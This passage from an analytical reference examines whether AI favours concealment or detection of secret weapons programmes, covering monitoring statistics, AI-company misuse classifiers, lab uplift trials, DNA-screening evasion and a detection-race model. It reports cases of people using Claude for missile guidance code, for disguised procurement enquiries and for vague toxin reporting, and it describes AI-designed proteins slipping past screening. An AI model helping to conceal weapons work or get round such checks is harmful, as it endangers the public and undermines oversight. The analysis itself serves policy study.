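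In practice, sources of information are seldom independent. A new trading company with few employees and an unclear owner may look odd in trade, ownership and payment records, whether it is a front or an honest start-up. Suppose the ownership check wrongly flags 30 per cent of the innocent companies that the trade check has already flagged, instead of 1 per cent. The two checks together would then leave about 1,200 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of all alarms would be real. A second database is therefore most useful when it records something different from the first.

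The NTI and C4ADS project produced about one lead for every 80,000 records, so it was far more selective than the tool in this example. That leaves analysts with fewer leads to check, but without follow-up nobody can calculate what share of the leads were real.

The same problem affects a search for buildings. If a country hides a small enrichment plant in one of 100,000 buildings large enough to hold it, software that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would produce about 100 false alarms. Analysts could compare the flagged buildings with power use, purchases and intelligence reports, but inspectors could hardly demand to enter them all.

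For biological programmes the share of real alarms would probably be lower still, because so many innocent buyers want the same equipment.

### Nuclear tests

Seismic monitoring is an easier task for machine learning because earthquakes supply a huge number of examples. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles and gases.

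An underground explosion pushes rock in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Allison and Herzog mention machine learning as one of the organisation's methods for telling explosions from earthquakes.

Before analysts can classify an event, they have to notice it and work out where it happened. NET-VISA, a system that the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described in 2013, helps with this step. It calculates which set of events would best explain the signals that all the stations have recorded, taking into account where earthquakes usually happen, how waves travel through the Earth and how often each station misses a signal. The three scientists reported that it missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the organisation's existing automatic system, and found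 some that human analysts had missed. The organisation's analysts have since used it alongside the older system.

Seismic data can show that there was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after a nuclear test. The gas may reach detectors late or not at all. After North Korea's test in February 2013, the network took 55 days to detect any xenon from it. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of its different forms and use weather models to trace it back to a source. Software can help sort these signals, but there are few recent tests to learn from, as North Korea carried out only six between 2006 and 2017.

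Better test monitoring makes a secret explosion harder to get away with, but it comes too late to give early warning of a programme.

### Scientific papers, tenders and customs records

The IAEA's software continuously collects public documents from the web, and analysts review and label them. Parada and colleagues point out that the analysts search for particular words, so they can miss a paper that describes the same work in different terms. The agency has tried machine learning that ranks documents by relevance and sorts them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

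Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can translate and summarise documents, extract the names of people and companies, and match documents by meaning. They might flag a public tender (an invitation to bid) or a customs record that describes a controlled machine without using its usual name.

These models also make things up, and the experts at the IAEA's workshop regarded such errors as unavoidable in current language models. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a library the agency has chosen and gives them to the model with the question. An analyst can check the answer against those passages, but the model can still misread them, and the software may miss important ones.

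The IAEA's reported uses of AI are modest so far. By mid-2025 it had introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own computers, mainly for administrative work. It had also begun using software to read declarations that states submit on paper, and was making progress with machine learning for collecting public information. Confidentiality slows this work because the agency can't simply send a state's nuclear secrets to a commercial AI service. In January 2026 it was still asking for outside help to process documents in many languages on a secure network with no internet connection.

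No published test appears to show how often a language model can find a secret weapons programme from papers, tenders and customs data. Such a test would be hard to design because the model would already know the answers to famous cases. A researcher could give it only documents from before 1991 and ask which countries had secret programmes, but it would have read about Iraq during its training. A fair test would need cases the model had never encountered, which governments keep classified or haven't discovered.

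### Too few examples to learn from

Machine learning usually needs many examples, and there are very few confirmed secret weapons programmes. Bleek counts 17 countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme. Suppose researchers trained a model on 12 of these and tested it on the other five, and it recognised four. Its measured success rate would be 80 per cent, but with only five test cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The list of biological weapons programmes is about as long, and the records are much worse.

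Labelled pictures are scarce too, so Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2023), in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, generated artificial images of the containers that hold uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. They trained models on these images and tested them on real ones. Kim highlights their warning that a model can learn features unrelated to the object it is meant to find. For instance, a model that has learned to recognise a container's typical background could fail when the container is somewhere else.

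The known examples are also unrepresentative, because they are the programmes that somebody found. A model trained on them would be best at finding programmes that resemble those already found. Before 1991, for example, a model trained on other countries' enrichment programmes might well have overlooked Iraq's, which relied on an obsolete method.

One alternative is to train software to recognise normal trade or activity and flag anything unusual. This needs no examples of cheating, but it produces more false alarms because most unusual behaviour is innocent. Another is to adapt a large general-purpose model using a handful of labelled images. The workshop's experts thought this could give useful results, and the European camera tool works in a similar way. This approach is better suited to recognising objects, such as containers, than secret programmes, because researchers can take more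 photographs of objects.

### From an alarm to evidence

Other governments are unlikely to act on a computer's risk score without evidence they can check. The American proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the BWC has the same problem.

Kim expects political resistance as well. Many non-nuclear-weapon states already consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair because it lets five countries keep their weapons. They may object to stronger surveillance while those five make little progress on disarmament. They could also reasonably ask whether an AI system trained on data from a few countries works equally well in theirs, and who decides how many false alarms are acceptable.

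The IAEA's workshop concluded that AI can't replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. In practice, software can suggest where to look, while people gather the evidence. If an AI tool picks out one invoice among millions, the invoice itself can persuade a sceptical government without anyone having to trust the tool. A score that depends on thousands of faint patterns is much less useful, even if accurate, because no one can explain it to the state under suspicion.

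Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, also weakens human review. In a 2023 experiment led by the German radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced classified about 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the score fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Reading mammograms differs from inspecting nuclear plants, and no comparable figures seem to exist for safeguards. Still, the experiment suggests that having a person approve the result doesn't guarantee an independent check.

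Automation bias could cause two kinds of mistake in safeguards. An analyst might accept a false alarm about a country that already has a bad reputation, much as American analysts accepted weak evidence about Iraq in 2002. An inspector might also stop checking the events that the software discards. When a tool reduces 700 events to 11, a mistake among the other 689 could go unnoticed for years. Inspectors could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the discarded events, although that would use up some of the time saved.

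### AI companies as a source of warning

AI companies can see what people ask their models, which is evidence that inspectors have never had. A user who wants help with a weapon may reveal an intention long before there is a building to photograph. AI companies look for dangerous requests with classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. They can then block the answer, have staff review the account, close it or contact the authorities.

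Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a classifier for nuclear weapons requests with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic built it from indicators, provided by the government's experts, that help to separate weapons work from legitimate questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The company tested the classifier on a few hundred artificial prompts instead of real users' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, catching about 95 per cent of the weapons-related prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones.

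That is a good result for a first test, but a few hundred prompts can't show how the classifier would perform on millions of conversations. If it raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, its real rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1 per cent. Among a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, that would mean 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms after it began using the classifier on real conversations, when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. It reduced them by adding a further review of flagged conversations, together and in context.

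Cooperation between AI companies and nuclear specialists is still new. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that the two communities had had little contact, and that AI developers had paid more attention to biological weapons. One possible reason is that nuclear weapons work requires specialist knowledge and access to secrets. Case Lackner and Kara's research centre in Vienna and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, held two online meetings in 2025 to start a conversation. The meetings concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities, so they dealt mainly with criminals and terrorists and less with governments building bombs in secret.

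Monitoring by AI companies could matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a small biological programme leaves few other traces. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards on its most capable model against requests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But biology students, doctors and vaccine researchers ask many questions that would also interest a weapons maker, so it is difficult to tell them apart from one. A company also sees only what a user types, and usually can't check who the user is or what equipment they have.

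No treaty requires an AI company to pass a warning to the IAEA, and the BWC has no inspectorate that could receive one. Whether a warning reaches someone who can investigate it depends on the company's policies and on the laws of the country where it operates.

The biggest gap is that a company can monitor only the models it runs itself. When a developer publishes the files needed to run a model, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and use it on a private computer, and the developer has no record of what they ask. A government with its own computers and technical staff can run such a model more easily than a small group, so monitoring is more likely to catch a careless individual than a state programme.

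## What does AI add to concealment and to the programme itself?

AI could help a proliferator by shortening a weapons programme, by shrinking it so that there are fewer employees and purchases to notice, or by helping to deceive the people looking for it. A shorter or smaller programme would be less likely to be discovered even if satellites, inspectors and spies stayed as good as they are now.

### Why length and size matter

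The table applies the earlier formula for the chance of discovery, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to a programme that would normally take ten years and has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much AI shortens or shrinks a real weapons programme.

| Programme | Years | Yearly chance of discovery | Chance of discovery overall | Chance of escaping |
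|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 20% | 89% | 11% |
| Shorter | 5 | 20% | 67% | 33% |
| Smaller | 10 | 10% | 65% | 35% |
| Shorter and smaller | 5 | 10% | 41% | 59% |

Halving the length of a secret programme has nearly the same effect as halving the yearly chance of detecting it. If AI did both, more than five times as many programmes would escape detection.

How much AI lowers the chance of discovery also depends on which stage it shortens. The hypothetical nuclear programme described earlier spent three years on planning and purchasing, four on building and running a plant, and three on assembling weapons, and it faced an 82 per cent chance of discovery. If AI cut the first and last stages to one year each, the programme would take six years instead of ten, but the chance of discovery would fall only to 78 per cent. If AI instead cut the plant stage to two years, the programme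 would take eight years and the chance of discovery would fall to 64 per cent.

AI is likely to save the most time on desk work, which is already hard to detect. It can't make concrete set or push uranium through a given set of centrifuges any faster. But it might shorten the plant stage indirectly, by helping engineers avoid the kind of mistakes that delayed Khan's customers by years.

A biological programme has no comparable stage that exposes it. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent every year, shortening the programme from ten years to five would lower the overall chance of discovery from 40 to 23 per cent. More of the work is also research, which AI is better placed to speed up.

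### Fewer people and fewer orders

Suppose each employee of a secret programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. With 300 staff, the most that South Africa's bomb programme employed at one time, the yearly chance of exposure through staff would be about 14 per cent. If AI cut the staff to 100, it would be about 5 per cent. The real reduction is probably smaller, because AI would tend to replace programmers and clerks before the senior scientists who know what the programme is for.

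The best public evidence that AI can replace staff in weapons work concerns conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude and gave each a role, such as writing code or checking it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude, along with software that operated a web browser, to do much of a procurement clerk's work, including finding foreign suppliers and drafting enquiries that hid who the final customers were.

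These groups avoided hiring people who might talk, but they left records with Anthropic, an American company, which closed their accounts and passed information to others. This protection is limited because some work doesn't depend on Claude. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without it, and a Chinese military researcher in a third case was running a separate model on an internal network. The procurement work was also hard to recognise because each request looked mundane. Anthropic can describe only the cases it caught, and none of them involved a nuclear weapon.

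Fewer purchases would help a proliferator too. In the earlier example, a programme that needed 20 suspect shipments, each with a one in ten chance of seizure, had an 88 per cent chance of losing at least one. Needing only ten would reduce that chance to 65 per cent. AI can't replace uranium or steel, but Allison and Herzog expect that proliferators could combine it with 3D printing to make parts they would otherwise have to buy. Montgomery replies that printing creates new orders to watch for, such as the special metal powders that printers need, some of which governments already control. Printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as ordinary ones.

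### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of this assumes that AI helps people do difficult technical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

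Over eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant.

The AI group did slightly better on most measures short of that, with a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times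 as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Its planners had expected about 19 per cent to complete them without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a smaller one.

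Participants' opinions of AI were less favourable than the forecasts. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial also left out the parts of a weapons programme that are most likely to be detected. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and nobody had to scale anything up or turn it into a weapon.

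### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* had argued that people overrate this barrier, because three models from 2024 could put the necessary steps into words. The trial was a harder test because novices had to act on a model's words in a laboratory, and mostly they couldn't.

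Bad advice may explain much of that failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on one task that began with a design choice people could make entirely on a computer. Sixty people got as far as that choice, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate in the lab for people with a workable design was therefore about 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

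They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. If all 60 people had started with a workable design and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished that task instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the people who chose unworkable designs may also have been worse at lab work.

Other tests point to larger gains on work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude went from below to above the level of leading experts within about a year on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

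A trial by the AI company Reflection seems to point the other way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial compared the two models with each other, had few participants and included no laboratory work, so it can't show how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

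No laboratory trial as large as Hong's appears to have tested the models of late 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Hong's result as a snapshot of mid-2025, which is the safest reading.

Novices are also the wrong group for judging what AI offers a government, which can employ trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. But experts have less to learn. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI speeds up experienced scientists in a laboratory, which matters most for a state programme.

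### How developers rate their own models

The leading developers have been more cautious than the trial's headline result suggests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns weapons that nobody has made before.

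According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold but still called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold too. In November 2026 it decided that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

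OpenAI made a similar decision earlier. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

These ratings don't contradict Hong and colleagues. A company sets a rating to decide which safeguards to apply, so it has reason to act before it is sure. It also relies heavily on written tests and expert opinion, which are better at measuring what a model knows than what a user can do with it. The ratings are useful evidence that developers can no longer rule out serious help from their models, but they don't show that anyone has built a weapon faster.

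Anthropic has also changed its view of how much its models could help experts. It says its 2025 models were clearly well short of being able to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

### What state-linked laboratories have asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Most had links to state programmes or institutions. All worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and reached Claude through intermediaries or disguised connections.

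The help they got varied widely. In one case, a classifier blocked requests involving a grant application that named a military research institute and was for work on making a virus spread more easily. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged provided mostly clerical help. Another user had a stronger model draft an entire grant application, from the hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. It concerned a family of viruses that includes smallpox.

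Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that AI can speed up paperwork and planning in a state laboratory, but not that it has sped up a weapons programme.

A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. The reports' official readers would have learned little from them, but Anthropic could see the instruction.

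### Can a weak state make use of AI?

Montgomery doubts that new technology will change the balance much, and divides its spread into four stages. A state first has to get access to the technology, then use it, then fit it into the rest of its programme, and finally cope with other countries' reactions. It can fail at any stage. Access doesn't bring the tacit knowledge needed to use a complicated technology well, and a country without enough engineers, money or industry may do worse pursuing an advanced design than a simple one.

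Poor government causes trouble at the third stage. According to research that Montgomery cites, dictators who rule through personal loyalty seek nuclear weapons more often than other leaders but succeed less often. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium teams competed with each other, which harmed the programme, and Libya may have wanted its programme partly to trade away in negotiations. A chatbot would not have solved either problem. At the fourth stage, other countries respond, as they did when they tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. Montgomery therefore expects the net effect of AI to be small.

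Allison and Herzog reply that AI is unlike the hardware in those cases. Ordinary businesses and students already use general-purpose models, so a state is likely to have skilled users before it starts a weapons programme. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. Developers also have commercial reasons to make models good at all of science and engineering, and some of that skill carries over to weapons work. Above all, Allison and Herzog think AI may pass on tacit knowledge automatically, which would weaken the main obstacle Montgomery identifies.

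The comparison with drones makes their case look stronger than it is. A racing pilot's skill is close to what a military drone operator needs, but using a chatbot to write reports brings no one closer to running an enrichment plant. Hong's trial supports Montgomery on tacit knowledge for novices using mid-2025 models, although Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that better models will remove part of the barrier. Montgomery's point about bad government is harder to answer, because a model can't stop a dictator from interfering with the engineers' work.

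Allison and Herzog also argue that AI could prompt new weapons programmes even if it doesn't work well. A government that once thought a bomb too difficult may now think AI makes it feasible, and try to build one. If the government is wrong, it will probably fail, but those searching for secret programmes will have one more to find.

### The possible and the plausible

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), who have both worked for many years on American policy towards chemical and biological weapons, think dramatic scenarios about AI already get too much attention. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, they complain that hypothetical AI-designed germs dominate the headlines while Russia uses a real chemical weapon, chloropicrin, in Ukraine. The US government has closed or shrunk several offices that employed specialists, and in 2024 it stopped paying for a University of Maryland database of actual attacks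 and plots by non-state groups. Arnold and Mauroni argue that, with fewer people to question them, frightening stories can draw funding away from known threats.

They accept that concerns about AI and biology "may be valid", but object that many scenarios skip the steps between knowing something and having a weapon, and rest on assumptions nobody has tested. Hong's trial is a good example of the kind of test they want. Before it began, experts and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the share who did.

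However, past incidents are a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. A database of old attacks can't include one that used a model released last month, and waiting for the first case to settle the question would risk serious harm. Arnold and Mauroni also concentrate on the claim that anyone with a chatbot could become a bioterrorist. A state with laboratories and trained staff needs much less help from AI, so the claim that AI saves such a state some time is more plausible.

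### Screening orders for DNA

Some biological work depends on a purchase that sellers can check. Scientists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes DNA to specification. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare each order with lists of genes from dangerous microbes and toxins. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it before the company makes the DNA. In most countries this screening has been voluntary.

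*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI had opened a gap in this system. The team, led from Microsoft, worked with DNA companies and makers of screening software, and used AI design tools to produce altered versions of hazardous proteins. It produced more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening software couldn't reliably recognise them.

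Microsoft reported that the team then spent ten months developing a patch and sending it to DNA companies around the world. Afterwards, the screening tools caught, on average, 97 per cent of the versions that the team's computer models rated most likely to still work like the originals.

The experiment was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear from the study how many of the redesigned versions would have been dangerous. The results show that AI can weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing, and that defenders can repair most of the damage if they look for it first. The fix works only at companies that screen their orders and keep their software up to date.

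Screening DNA orders defends better against small groups than against governments, because a state can make DNA in its own laboratories, much as Iraq made its own growth media. That would take more staff and equipment, which other detection methods might reveal.

### Forged evidence

AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. Montgomery notes that fabricated images and disinformation could give a proliferator cover. A government might release fake pictures to pass off a suspicious building as an ordinary factory, or flood the internet with so many rumours that a true report gets lost. It could also use forgeries to accuse a rival.

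Faked evidence is not new. The forged Niger documents were crude, and IAEA staff exposed them partly by checking names and dates against public information. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. A language model could help a forger avoid mistakes like that. In 2014 Russia published satellite images to support its claim that Ukraine had shot down a Malaysian airliner, and two years later analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that the images had been altered.

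Researchers have used AI to make convincing fake satellite images. In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used the street plan of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, to generate images of it with buildings and greenery in the style of Seattle or Beijing. They also built software that could often tell the fakes from real images, but forgers can improve their methods in response.

Forgery also weakens genuine evidence. Suppose analysts believe there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a hidden plant, and someone leaks a photograph of one. If such a photograph is 20 times as likely to appear when the plant exists as when it doesn't, the chance rises to about 69 per cent. If easily made forgeries reduce that ratio to two, the chance rises only to about 18 per cent. A guilty government can exploit this by calling real evidence fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney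 and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

Open-source analysts are especially exposed to deception because anyone can publish the material they collect. If someone plants a false document online, websites may copy it and AI tools may summarise it, and an analyst may then mistake one false claim for several independent reports. Software that gathers documents automatically makes this mistake more likely unless it also records where each claim first appeared.

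False accusations may do the most harm in biology, because there is no inspectorate to clear an innocent state. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia did not need AI to make the accusation, but with AI a government could support such a claim with hundreds of realistic documents, photographs and witness videos, which other countries would have to spend time disproving.

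Physical evidence is much harder to fake from a distance. Inspectors who take their own samples from a wall or measure a container don't have to trust a photograph. A government that buys images directly from several satellite companies can compare them with a picture that appears online. Better forgeries therefore make access to sites more valuable, and they do the most damage in countries that keep inspectors out.

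## Does AI tip the balance towards hiding or finding?

AI helps both sides, so the balance depends on which gains more. Allison and Herzog built the most explicit model of the race between hiders and detectors of nuclear weapons programmes. In it, the hiders overtake the detectors within a few years unless governments invest heavily in detection. This result depends mostly on how fast they assume each side will improve.

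### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog give each side a score. P measures how well proliferators can build and conceal a nuclear programme, and D measures how well detectors can find one. (P is unrelated to p, the yearly chance of discovery used in earlier sections.) The units are arbitrary, and only the gap, P − D, determines who has the advantage. In 2025, P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the gap is −30 and detectors start well ahead.

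P follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling is 120, because even excellent design software can't remove the limits that physics and materials set:

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025, and g sets the speed of growth. In the slowest scenario g is 0.23, which means doubling about every three years before the ceiling starts to slow growth. D instead rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

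The gap then sets the chance that detectors catch an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

When the two scores are equal, the chance is 55 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if hiders lead by 5 points. It never goes below 10 per cent, because the model assumes that monitoring always has some chance of working.

The last input is the number of attempts, 0.05 a year. Allison and Herzog get this by assuming that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. Multiplying each year's attempts by the chance of missing them, and summing over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

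### What the model predicts

In the slowest scenario, P passes D after about 6.3 years. Detectors catch nearly every attempt until shortly before then, and soon afterwards they miss most of them. The model gives an average of 0.5 attempts over the decade, of which 0.17 go undetected, so the chance of at least one undetected programme is 16 per cent.

AI advances faster in two other scenarios. In the middle one, g is 0.33 (doubling about every two years), and hiders take the lead after about 4.4 years. In the fastest, g is 1.19 (doubling every seven months), a rate based on measurements of the leading AI models, and hiders take the lead after little more than a year.

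Allison and Herzog also test two changes. One is a large early investment in detection, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points to D in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The other is opportunism, where governments notice that hiding has become easier and the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times the original.

| Undetected attempts in ten years | Slowest AI | Middle | Fastest AI |
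|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection upgrades | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Large investment in detection | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Large investment, with opportunism | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow AI scenario, halves it in the middle scenario, and barely reduces it in the fastest scenario unless opportunism is also present. In the fastest scenario, P reaches 105 by year 3, while all three big upgrades together bring D only to 82. Opportunism makes the biggest difference, raising the chance of at least one undetected programme in that scenario from 33 to 76 per cent.

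Solving the published equations directly gives figures within 0.01 of these when the number of attempts is constant. With opportunism and ordinary upgrades, it gives 0.42 instead of 0.36 and 1.34 instead of 1.44. These differences don't change the overall pattern.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Equation 2 in the published article, an early version of the detection formula, has a sign error that gives detectors almost no chance of success when they are 30 points ahead. Equation 5, the version shown above, has the right sign and fits the published results, so the error seems to be confined to the text.

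The model's starting point is a bigger problem, because it in effect assumes that no state could have hidden a nuclear programme in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the late discoveries in Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of the curve, 0.4, to match the IAEA's goal of a 90 per cent chance of detection. But with the starting lead of 30 points, the formula gives detectors a chance of more than 99.99 per cent, and a lead of only about 5 points would give 90 per cent. The IAEA's goal also applies only to sampling declared material.

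If the curve is flattened so that a 30-point lead does give 90 per cent, the risk with ordinary upgrades barely changes, but investment in detection helps less. In the slowest scenario, the large investment would reduce undetected attempts by about 70 per cent, from 0.18 to 0.05, instead of the 98 per cent that Allison and Herzog report.

The result depends most on the two growth curves, one for hiders and one for detectors. Over ten years, hiders gain 60 points in the slowest scenario and 100 in the fastest, while detectors gain 9 in both. No measurement supports either curve, and choosing these curves almost guarantees that hiders eventually lead.

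One way to test this is to let detection improve in the same way as concealment. Suppose D still starts at 50 but follows a logistic curve with the same g and the same ceiling of 120:

D = 120 / (1 + 1.4e^(−gt))

The results are this reference's own calculation, and leave everything else in the model unchanged.

| Undetected attempts in ten years | Slowest AI | Middle | Fastest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
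| Detection improves in two small steps, as published | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Detection improves on the same curve as concealment | About 0 | About 0 | 0.13 |

Hiders never overtake detectors in this version. Some risk remains in the fastest scenario because both sides get close to the ceiling within a few years and the gap almost disappears. Under the formula, detectors have only a 55 per cent chance when the sides are level. Nobody knows which side has the higher ceiling, but the detectors' chance would settle at about 98 per cent if theirs were 10 points higher than the hiders' and about 12 per cent if it were 10 points lower.

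The recalculation is no more a forecast than the original, and detection may well improve more slowly than concealment. But hiders win in one version and searchers in the other, so the model can't show which side will win.

The model also gives detectors only one chance to catch each attempt, with odds that depend on the year of the attempt, but real programmes last for years. Even if much better concealment left detectors with only a 10 per cent chance each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding a ten-year programme.

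Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula it would reduce the risk by about 6 per cent. Halving it would take a minimum of 55 per cent. They also check their figure of 0.05 attempts a year against the secret programmes discovered since 1991. If some programmes went undetected, the true rate is higher, and every result in the table should rise in proportion.

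The model is still useful for showing which facts would matter. Allison and Herzog call it a way to structure the analysis, not a prediction. Its most useful point is that the number of attempts can rise along with the chance of going undetected, so a moderate loss of detection could have a large effect.

### Why hiders might gain more

Commercial customers pay for the development of AI models that a proliferator can also use. Detection tools have few customers, so governments have to pay for purpose-built ones. Allison and Herzog think this difference could keep concealment ahead of detection for a long time.

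Inspection agencies also adopt new tools slowly. They have to test software, protect the secrets of the states they inspect, and persuade their members to accept the method, while a proliferator can download a model without anyone's approval.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about computer security. It accepts that heavy spending by both sides may eventually favour defenders, but points out that this requires the defenders to spend the money. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations don't, and are left using old tools against attackers who have new ones. The IAEA, with a frozen budget and members who pay late, is more like these organisations than the technology companies.

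Hiders also have an easier goal. They only have to look like one of many innocent companies or laboratories, not defeat every sensor, and among so many, even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms. If AI also lets them hire fewer people and order less from abroad, searchers will have less evidence to find.

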